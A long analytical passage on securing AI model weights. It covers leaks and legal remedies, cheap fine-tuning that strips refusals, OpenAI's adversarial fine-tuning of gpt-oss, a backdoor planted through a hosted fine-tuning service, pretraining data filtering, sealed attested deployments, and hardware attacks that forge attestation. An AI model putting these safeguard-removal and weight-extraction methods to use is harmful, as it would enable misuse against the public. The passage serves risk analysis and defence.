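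How much a leak adds also depends on who gets the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the deliberate publication of weights and calculates how much ability it adds for each group, compared with keeping the model restricted. After *t* years, the expected gain is

gain = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise find a substitute, for example by stealing one or building its own. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, publication gives the attackers 39% of the model's value to them, and the defenders 50%. Opportunists who have no other route to such a model gain nearly all of its value to them.

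A leak is worse in one respect than the publication Commey describes. Most defenders would miss out on the benefit that criminals get, because a hospital or bank cannot lawfully run a stolen model. But the figure for opportunists probably overstates how long their advantage lasts, because an open-weight model that anyone can download catches up after some months and gives them a substitute.

A leak is therefore likely to matter only briefly if the model is several months old and only an ordinary step ahead of others. If the model is new and has a large lead, a leak could do serious harm even if comparable models are scarce only for a short time. Repeated leaks can also turn these short periods into a continuous one. If a developer releases a new model every four months and the same careless customer leaks each one as soon as it arrives, attackers always have the latest version.

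### What contracts and the law can do

A contract lets the developer act against the recipient. It can limit which employees may access the files, allow inspections, require the recipient to report a break-in immediately, and set a payment the recipient owes if the weights leak. These terms are mainly useful before a leak, because they give the recipient a reason to be careful.

After a leak, the developer can recover money from the customer, but only as much as the customer has. If a leak did $1 billion of harm and the customer had $50 million, at least 95% would go uncompensated. Most of that harm might fall on members of the public, who are not parties to the contract. If the customer is a foreign government, it may be impossible to sue at all.

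Strangers who download a leaked file have signed nothing, but trade-secret law can still apply to them. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can be liable for acquiring or using a secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. Warnings such as the letters Microsoft sent to downloaders in 2004, and the notices it placed on file-sharing networks, make it hard for recipients to claim they did not know.

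The act protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that entrusts weights to a few customers under strict terms should meet that condition. Mistral might have had more trouble meeting it, since Mensch said the company had distributed the miqu model "quite openly". The law also leaves rivals free to reach the same result on their own, so a developer has no claim against a rival that independently builds an equally capable open-weight model.

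A trade secret can lose its legal protection once enough people know it. After the Windows leak, a Connecticut man named William Genovese offered copies of the code for sale on his website. He argued that the code was no longer secret because it was already on the internet. In 2005 a federal court rejected this argument, holding that an illicit release does not end protection if the secret has not become generally known. Genovese pleaded guilty and received a two-year prison sentence.

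The film and electronics industries had less success in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, where they sued people who had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In 2004, a California appeals court decided that an order against posting it was unjustified, because the program had spread so widely before the order that the information was probably no longer secret. The same could easily happen to a leaked model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a developer may have only days to act.

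Takedown notices, which rest on copyright, are faster than lawsuits. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that promptly removes material after a proper notice is generally not liable for what its users posted. A user who disputes the notice can ask for the material back, and the site normally restores it within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Large sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face act on these notices. But BitTorrent has no central site that could remove a file, and websites in some countries ignore American notices.

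Takedowns may also work less well for weights than for source code. Copyright clearly covers code that people have written, but US law requires a human author, and it is uncertain whether numbers produced by automated training qualify. Meta's notices over LLaMA did not lead to a ruling on that question. If weights have no copyright, their developer would have to rely on trade-secret law, which has no comparable notice system, and would need a court order unless the website chose to help.

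These remedies work best against people and companies with something to lose. A bank will not knowingly run a stolen model, and a cloud company will not openly sell access to one. The remedies therefore protect much of the developer's revenue, because the customers who pay the most are also the easiest to sue. A criminal who runs a leaked model in private can ignore the remedies until an investigator connects a crime to the machine the model runs on.

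## Changing a model by fine-tuning

Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, for example to adapt it to a bank's paperwork or to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning therefore affects both the recipient's own misuse (M in the earlier expression) and the harm from a leak (L).

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Suppose a bank wants a model to summarise loan contracts in its house style. Staff collect a few hundred contracts with good summaries. A training program gives the model each contract, measures how likely the model was to produce the staff's summary, and adjusts the weights to make that summary more likely. In symbols, it looks for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

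Σ −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

p is the probability that the changed model gives the wanted answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. An answer with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the sum, while one with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1. Each adjustment of the weights is called a step, and fine-tuning can take from a dozen steps to many thousands.

The program can train small add-on matrices, like those in Bulut's tests, instead of changing every weight. This shortcut is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67 million numbers, but a typical add-on for it holds about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. People who could never afford to train the whole model can often afford to train the add-ons.

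Refusals are easier to remove than abilities because a model learns them later and from far less data. Most of what it knows comes from training on trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training teaches it when to hold back what it can do, so the underlying knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who described fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. A little more training can remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything new. Anyone who wants an ability the model never had must supply the examples to teach it.

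### What it costs to remove refusals

In the best-known early measurement, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model and, through OpenAI's paid service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After training on 100 harmful examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst score rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. Even training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request.

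Removing the safety training from larger models costs more, but not much more. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* cites a test of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters. An expert cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, while preserving nearly all its abilities. If such a model cost $300 million to develop, as in the earlier example, the computing needed to remove its refusals would cost less than one 600,000th of that.

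People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who downloads one of these models gets it with the safeguards disabled, without paying for the fine-tuning.

### Altering source code and altering weights

Removing a restriction from source code can be just as easy. If a program won't start without a valid licence, a programmer with the complete source code can find the check, delete it and rebuild the program, perhaps in an afternoon. A coding agent might need only minutes. It takes longer if the restriction is spread through the program, and deleting it has no effect if the vendor enforces it on its own server. The entries for source code below are rough estimates because they depend heavily on the program.

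| | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a restriction | Minutes to weeks of a programmer's time | Hours of work and, in published tests, from under $0.20 to about $500 |
| Skill | Reading the language and rebuilding the program | Running standard training software, without knowing how the model works inside |
| Adding an ability | Writing it, which may take months | Collecting examples, which work best where the model is already nearly able |
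| Checking the result | Reading the changed lines and testing | Testing only, since other behaviour may have shifted |

Weights are not always easier to alter than code. A fine-tuner has the advantage of not needing to understand the model, but can't guarantee that the rest of its behavior will stay the same. A programmer can make a small change to code and leave the rest exactly as it was.

The larger difference is in what people can do after the change. Removing the licence check from a word processor gives them a free word processor, whereas removing the refusals from an advanced model gives them its help with every harmful task it is capable of, including tasks they had not thought of when they did the training.

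### Losing safeguards by accident

A customer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary public datasets of instructions and answers that a company might use to make a model more helpful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received the worst score.

| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
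| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the weakened refusals. The model may partly forget its refusal training while it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a customer that checked only a few topics might miss the damage. Larger adjustments per training step generally made the damage worse.

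These models date from 2023, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless fine-tuning still made newer open-weight models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less than deliberate attacks did.

Ordinary software has no close equivalent. A programmer who changes a report's layout does not normally weaken the login check, and if they do, someone can find the faulty lines. The bank with the loan contracts gets a better summariser but sees no sign that anything else has changed.

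The bank can reduce the risk by adding examples of proper refusals to its training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 such examples into the Alpaca data, the share of worst answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. So the bank also needs to retest the model after each fine-tune and run its own filters. Qi and colleagues thought it unclear who would be liable if a customer's fine-tune removed a safeguard and someone was harmed. The developer could argue that the customer had changed the product.

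### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Removing refusals reveals what a model can already do, but a determined attacker might also train it to do more. OpenAI tried this on the larger of its two open-weight gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build such a model from scratch.

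The fine-tuning used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its general abilities intact. Further rounds aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in hacking, where it practised on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

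They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which Los Alamos runs. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it thinks a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

In biology, the training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused requests. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's three other tests. Human experts remained far better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

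The hacking training had almost no effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on a promising approach too early, which OpenAI had already trained hard to correct.

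Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open-weight models but would not do so significantly. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, had reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, although OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests.

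OpenAI wanted to release the model, which is a reason to treat its results with caution. But it did not give the rival models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and that better tools around the model might have raised its scores. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level. Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

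The reassuring result from the gpt-oss tests depends on how capable the model was before fine-tuning. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well short of the High threshold in hacking. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown flaws in major software. An attacker with the weights of a model like that would need little extra capability from fine-tuning. A developer deciding whether to entrust such a model to an outside party can learn more from how the gpt-oss tests were done than from their result.

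### Removing knowledge before training

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter discarded more than 8% of the documents, and even a two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They tested the models with questions about harmless topics closely related to biological weapons.

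The filtered models did much worse on those questions and about as well as before on everything else. They also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a competing method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of a subject. This is an advantage for honest customers, because they can't accidentally remove a safeguard that consists of missing knowledge.

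The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous subjects well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied passages defeated every defence they tried. Filtering also seems to do little to prevent behaviour that needs no exact knowledge, such as abusive language. The models were small, were evaluated only on test questions, and were not competitive with other models of their size.

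Ten thousand steps is also less work than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 if the attacker has suitable data. Getting that data may be the main obstacle. The documents and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

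Three newer studies have tested the limits of this approach. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power. That figure describes how little the model learns in its original training, not how much more work an attacker has to do afterwards.

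Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the attacker's work directly. They filtered out medical documents and, at intervals during training, also pushed the model away from predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting such papers. For models with about a billion parameters, the counts were:

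| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million |

The combined method multiplied the work by twenty, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. But two million tokens is about as much text as fifteen or twenty novels, and roughly one ten-thousandth of the model's original training data. Predicting the text of medical papers is also easier than answering medical questions, on which the suppressed models stayed behind for longer, so the token counts are not comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

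Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that work with proteins instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, this took at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may be harder to undo in much larger models, but they concluded that someone with modest resources and the right data can undo it.

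### Defences under outside testing

Most proposed defences try to make a finished model's refusals harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result in tests by others is several hundred steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge.

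*TamperBench* is the broadest common test so far. Hossain and colleagues took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences built in, and attacked each in nine ways. They tried about 40 settings per attack, because a defence that stops one setting may fail against another. A score from 0 to 1 measured how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a badly damaged model would be of little use to a criminal.

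Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The best of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models, but none withstood the full range of attacks. Short trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that size gives no protection. The benchmark tests only refusals, so its results are not evidence against filtering.

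Some of the defences did help against a weaker attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Booster, for example, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues adjusted its settings, but it cut another's only to 0.41. The weaker attack is closer to what happens when a company trains a model on carelessly collected data, so these defences may be worth having in a model that goes to a bank, even though a thief could defeat them.

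### The recipient and the next holder

Banks and ministries seem unlikely to retrain a model for crime. A bank wants the model for tasks such as summarising contracts, and misusing it could lose the bank its licence and breach its agreement with the developer. Ministries are harder to predict, because a security service may want a model that doesn't refuse work the service considers legitimate but the developer does not. At either institution, a single employee with access to the weights could retrain the model for crime without approval. But most commercial customers are more likely to remove a model's safeguards by accident than on purpose.

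*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that developers also sell fine-tuning on their own servers, so restricting who gets the weights addresses only part of the problem. It cites the ten-example attack, which Qi and colleagues carried out through OpenAI's service without holding the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* replies that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. It is right about irreversibility, but its claim about cost is doubtful because the hosted attack cost less than $0.20.

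A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the training data, mix in examples of refusals, test the result, keep its filters running and close the account. Inspection and testing can fail, and OpenAI's checks flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in 2023. Qi and colleagues also planted a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. The model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63.3% with it, so it would have passed a standard test. OpenAI could still have deleted that model once it learned of the problem. But customers who must keep their records on site cannot use a hosted fine-tuning service. They will fine-tune without the developer's supervision unless hardware restricts what they can do with the weights.

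Fine-tuning draws mostly on abilities a model already has, as the hacking tests on gpt-oss showed, so it is a small worry for a weak model but not for a strong one. Some open-weight models have hardly any refusals to remove. In tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. On average it got to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. If one of those American models leaked, its refusals would do almost nothing to stop a criminal from removing them and gaining that extra hacking ability.

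When the recipient is careful, the danger comes mainly from whoever obtains the copy next. A developer estimating the harm from a leak should assume that the model will answer anything it can, since removing its refusals by fine-tuning costs a few hundred dollars. The recipient's own changes can make a leak worse. A laboratory that studies defences against biological weapons may need a model that does not refuse questions about them, and a thief who took that copy would not need to remove those refusals.

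The developer can still choose which version to hand over. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights, which the developer can remove before delivery. One training run produces a full model for a few trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. Microsoft similarly showed governments selected parts of Windows. A bank doesn't need a model that knows virology, so its copy could leave that knowledge out, and a thief who stole the copy would need both the right data and computing power to restore it. Hacking is harder to separate out because it relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and computer defence, which a bank wants.

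## Sealed deployments that let a customer use weights without copying them

A developer may be unable to remove hacking skills from a model it supplies to a bank, but it can still try to keep the bank from copying the weights. In a sealed deployment, the model runs in the customer's building, inside hardware meant to hide the weights from everyone there. The customer sends prompts and receives answers. If the hardware works as intended, a careless employee can't post the weights online, and nobody on site can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

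### From an encrypted file to a running model

A computer needs the actual numbers to run a model. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, note that they cost orders of magnitude more than running a model normally. Unencrypted weights therefore have to exist somewhere in the customer's building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the developer of Claude, describes how to confine them to memory that nobody can read. With an expiry date added, the sequence is as follows:

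1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its hands. It keeps the decryption key in a key service, a system that unlocks data only for approved requests. The encrypted file can then sit on ordinary disks.
2. The customer's server starts a loading program in a protected area of the processor. The hardware keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of that area's memory and turns off debugging tools.
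3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software that has started, called a measurement, and signs a report containing it. This is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this protected area can open.
5. The loading program decrypts the weights and runs the model. Some GPUs can protect their own memory too, so the weights stay encrypted on the way from the processor to the GPU.
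6. The permission expires after a set time. The program has to ask for a new one, and if it gets none it must stop and erase the key.

The security of a sealed deployment depends heavily on who controls the key service. The easiest option is to run it in the developer's account with the cloud company that hosts the model. But an intruder who takes over that account, or the cloud company itself, could change the rules with a small edit and decrypt the weights. Running the key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network. The key service can also run inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves. This is the hardest version to build, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report on securing weights as effectively requiring it for the most dangerous models.

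Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the GPU as a single device and don't address the connections between GPUs. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs eight chips that constantly exchange data, so a complete design must protect those connections too.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest is a draft open standard for specifying when a key service may release a key. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from September 2026, explains it using the example of a company that wants an AI agent to answer questions about confidential records. The company runs the machines, while the model's developer wants only approved software to use the weights.

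The manifest is a small file that identifies one set of weights and lists the approved measurements. The builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. The key service stores the identity of the manifest it accepts, so a customer can't substitute a more permissive one.

When the customer's server asks for the key that decrypts the model, the key service sends it a random challenge that works only once. The chip has to include this challenge in its signed report, which stops anyone from reusing an old report. The report also contains a temporary public key that the protected area has just created. The key service uses this public key to encrypt the model's key, so someone who intercepts a legitimate server's report and passes it off as their own can't read the key they receive.

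The foundation's example includes two requests under the same manifest. In the first, the server reports the approved measurement, and the key service releases the key. In the second, the server reports a different measurement, as it would if someone had modified the software, so the key service refuses and records the reason as "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

The measurement is a fingerprint that changes completely when any part of the software changes. If a bank's engineer adds one line that saves the decrypted weights to a disk, the measurement no longer matches and the modified program never gets the key. Even a harmless security update prevents the program from getting the key until the builder and custodian approve the new version. They also have to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, get the key by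 passing the check, and use the flaw to extract the weights.

The example tested the rules in software, using artificial attestation reports and a placeholder key, and did not load a model. The standard's reference software also passed all 91 of its own checks, but none of them verified a GPU's signature. Agentic AI Foundation adds that an approved measurement identifies the software but does not make it safe. If the builder approves a program that can export the weights, the key service will release the key to it.

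Expiry is also difficult to enforce. The program has to renew its permission at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop answering and wipe the key. This requires a clock that the customer can't turn back and a reliable way to erase the key from memory, since marking the key as deleted in code does not prove that it is gone.

### Comparison with a code-reading room

Microsoft's Transparency Centers also let outsiders use protected material without taking it away. Officials read Windows code there under supervision, in a building Microsoft owns. A sealed deployment sits in the customer's own building, but the customer never sees the weights.

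A bank's staff therefore have nothing to memorise, but they have far more time to tamper than a visitor to a reading room, who gets a few supervised days. The bank has the machine for years, including times when nobody from the developer or the cloud company is watching. A chip can only resist the kinds of tampering its designers planned for.

The customer also loses most of the testing advantages of having the weights. It cannot read the model's internal activity, compute gradients or retrain a copy to look for hidden abilities unless the sealed software allows it. A government worried about backdoors would learn little more from a sealed model on its own premises than from the developer's hosted service.

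Reading source code still matters here, because everyone has to trust the loading program. The developer wants it not to leak the weights, and the customer wants it not to leak prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to read the program's source code. They also recommend a build process that gives identical results every time, which the British examiners of Huawei's equipment lacked. A thorough review is more realistic for a loading program than for a telephone network's software, because the program is far smaller and the same one can serve many models.

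### Claude in AWS AI Factories

In December 2026, Amazon made Claude available in customers' own data centres, the largest commercial test of on-premises deployment for a leading closed model. Claude runs there on machines that are part of AWS AI Factories, a service AWS had launched a year earlier. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), each installation serves one customer or a group the customer chooses, such as several agencies of one government.

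AWS says only its staff may operate the equipment. Installation takes roughly three to six months once the building is ready. The machines use Amazon's Trainium chips or NVIDIA's GPUs. They stay connected to a nearby AWS region, which customers use to manage them. But the model's work stays in the building, according to Business Quarter, unless the customer connects the model to outside services.

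Customers can choose from Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Wheatley reports that Claude Fable, the more capable model, is available only in a limited number of regions. Amazon named the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and the oil company Petrobras as organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises". Wheatley says Akbank is already using it, but Amazon's wording suggests that the installations may not have happened yet.

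The service's security depends on Nitro v7, the newest version of the hardware and firmware that AWS uses to isolate customers' work from its own staff. Amazon promises "Zero Operator Access" for both Trainium and NVIDIA chips, meaning that nobody who runs the machines can access what they are processing. Сизов (2026) reports in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that Amazon says Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises for the first time.

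Much about the service was still undisclosed days after the launch. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no public price, no description of running it without a network, no statement about who owns the weights on site, and no independent check of the zero-access promise. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* adds that customers would need to ask which logs leave the building, who decides when to retire an old model, and what happens to the hardware if they stop using the service. AWS sets prices individually, so some of these answers may be in contracts that outsiders don't see.

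### Hiding data and hiding weights

Zero operator access mainly addresses the customer's worry that AWS or Anthropic might read its prompts, not the risk that the customer might take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call protecting prompts and protecting weights independent aims, because a system may achieve either without the other, and prompts and weights take different routes through the machine. The people to keep out also differ, since AWS staff would usually try to reach a prompt through software, while a customer's employee could open the server.

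AWS says there is no mechanism for its staff to log in to Nitro machines or read their memory, and AWS (2026) says it has written these limits into its service terms, which makes them legally binding. AWS also describes a mathematical proof that one Nitro component lets no unauthorised information pass between virtual machines, the separate software computers that share one physical machine. In 2023 the security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's claims about an earlier version of Nitro. Cornelißen raises a legal question that hardware cannot settle. US law can require American companies to hand over data they control, but it is unclear how this applies to data that AWS says it cannot reach.

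There is less public information about protecting the weights from customers. Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", but the statement doesn't specify them. Other AWS documents suggest how the protection could work. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how an organisation can set up a machine so that even its own administrators cannot get in. Since September 2025, AWS (2025) has also offered attestation for machines with AI chips, which lets an outsider verify that a machine is configured this way.

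AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* comes closest to addressing the weights themselves. Mantle is software that runs models for Bedrock, AWS's model service. Its components that handle weights must produce signed attestation reports. AI Factories also run models through Bedrock, so they probably use similar protection, but AWS presumably designed Mantle for its own guarded buildings. Attestation proves which software is running and reveals much less about whether someone has attached equipment to the server.

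The claim about customers' data is therefore better supported than the claim about weights, although no outside party has published a test of either on Nitro v7. A customer deciding whether to send its records can check contract terms and earlier reviews, while an outsider judging how likely it is that the weights will leak has to rely mostly on the fact that Anthropic, which has the most to lose, was satisfied.

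### OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini

AWS also offers OpenAI's models in the same facilities through Bedrock, with all processing on site, according to AWS. Less is public about this arrangement than about the one for Claude. AWS does not name the models on its product page, so they could be open-weight or closed, since OpenAI offers both. Business Quarter describes them as proprietary, which would mean closed.

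Google started before Amazon. Since August 2025 it has offered its closed Gemini models through Google Distributed Cloud, a set of machines for customers' own sites. Amazon's "first time" therefore applies to Claude, not to leading closed models in general. One version of Google's system is air-gapped and never needs to connect to Google. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, announced in 2025 that its confidential computing would protect customers' prompts on these machines and guard the model against unauthorised access. On an isolated machine, any check before a key is released has to happen on site, or someone has to carry the permission in.

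### Watching for misuse without reading prompts

If nobody at AWS or Anthropic can see the prompts, neither company can read them for signs that a customer's employee is planning a cyberattack. They have more options on the hosted service, such as AWS's automated checks of stored prompts. Anthropic also requires data retention for safety review on its hosted Fable models. In an AI Factory, prompts and answers stay in the building. Neither company has explained publicly how safety review works there, or whether it is related to Fable's limited availability.

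Zero operator access keeps people out of the protected area, but programs such as filters can still run inside it. Attestation makes these filters harder to remove than ordinary ones. If the approved measurement covers both the model's software and its filter, a customer who deletes the filter changes the measurement and loses the key. This reduces misuse by the recipient (M in the earlier expression).

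A filter that only blocks requests is weaker than one that also reports them, because someone can keep rewording a refused request until one version gets through. On a hosted service, the developer might notice the attempts and close the account. A sealed program could instead send the developer a weekly count of blocked requests in each category, without their text. That would reveal an employee who had tried 500 times to get help with malware, but not one who succeeded on the first attempt.

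The customer could also keep the logs and review them itself, as a bank may already do for other software. This works against a rogue employee, but not if the customer's management, or a ministry's leadership, wants the misuse. A developer that entrusts a very capable model to a customer on these terms relies on the filter and on its choice of customer.

Customers can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. Hardware protection doesn't prevent this, because the customer is entitled to the answers. Because the developer can't see the prompts, it is also less likely to notice a customer collecting millions of answers.

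### Breaking the seal

Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed physical attacks among the risks in June 2025, and within months academics had shown that some of them are cheap. That autumn, a team including researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published *Battering RAM*, an attack that used a device costing about $50 to get past the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that worked against newer processors and memory and needed less than $1,000 of equipment. Both attacks need physical access to the server and work by interfering with the connection between the processor and its memory.

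*TEE.fail* is the more serious for sealed deployments because it could extract the secret keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with a signing key can forge a report about a protected area that does not exist. Because the report has a valid signature and an approved measurement, the key service releases the model's key to an ordinary machine. The researchers also showed that forged reports could undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection without breaking into the GPU itself.

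Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable for a cloud company's own data centre, which has guards and an owner with no wish to attack it. It is much less reassuring when the machine is in the building of the party who is not supposed to get the weights. RAND's report had already recommended protection against physical attack wherever theft of the weights would be especially dangerous.

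The researchers did not test Amazon's Nitro system, so their results do not show that anyone could extract Claude from an AI Factory. AWS could add locked cabinets, cameras and sensors that shut a server down when someone opens it, but it has not published which of these it requires. A mathematical proof about Nitro's software would not help, because it assumes the hardware works as designed. If someone finds a flaw in the hardware, a firmware update may not fix it, and the owner may have to replace chips in every affected building.

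Some developers have hoped to do without special hardware by changing the weights before releasing them. TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, replaces some of a model's weights with numbers derived from them. People can still run the model with these numbers, but up to eight times more slowly, so those who want full speed have a reason to pay.

Yang and colleagues tested six models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, and recovered at least 99.7% of each model's protected weights to within 1% of their true values. Recovering the largest model's weights took less than ten minutes and $0.22 of computing. TaylorMLP has no secret key, so its security depended on nobody finding a practical way to reverse the calculation.

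They also proposed stricter tests for later schemes, borrowed from cryptography. In one, a developer trains two different models on the same data, picks one by coin toss and releases it in protected form. The attacker sees both originals and the protected version, and has to say which original it came from. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = 2 × |P(correct) − 1/2|

An attacker who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A scheme that keeps the advantage close to 0 for every practical attacker leaks almost nothing about the weights. Yang and colleagues proved that such a scheme also prevents anyone from recovering the weights. The reverse does not hold, because a scheme could hide the exact weights and still let an attacker build a copy that works as well and runs faster.

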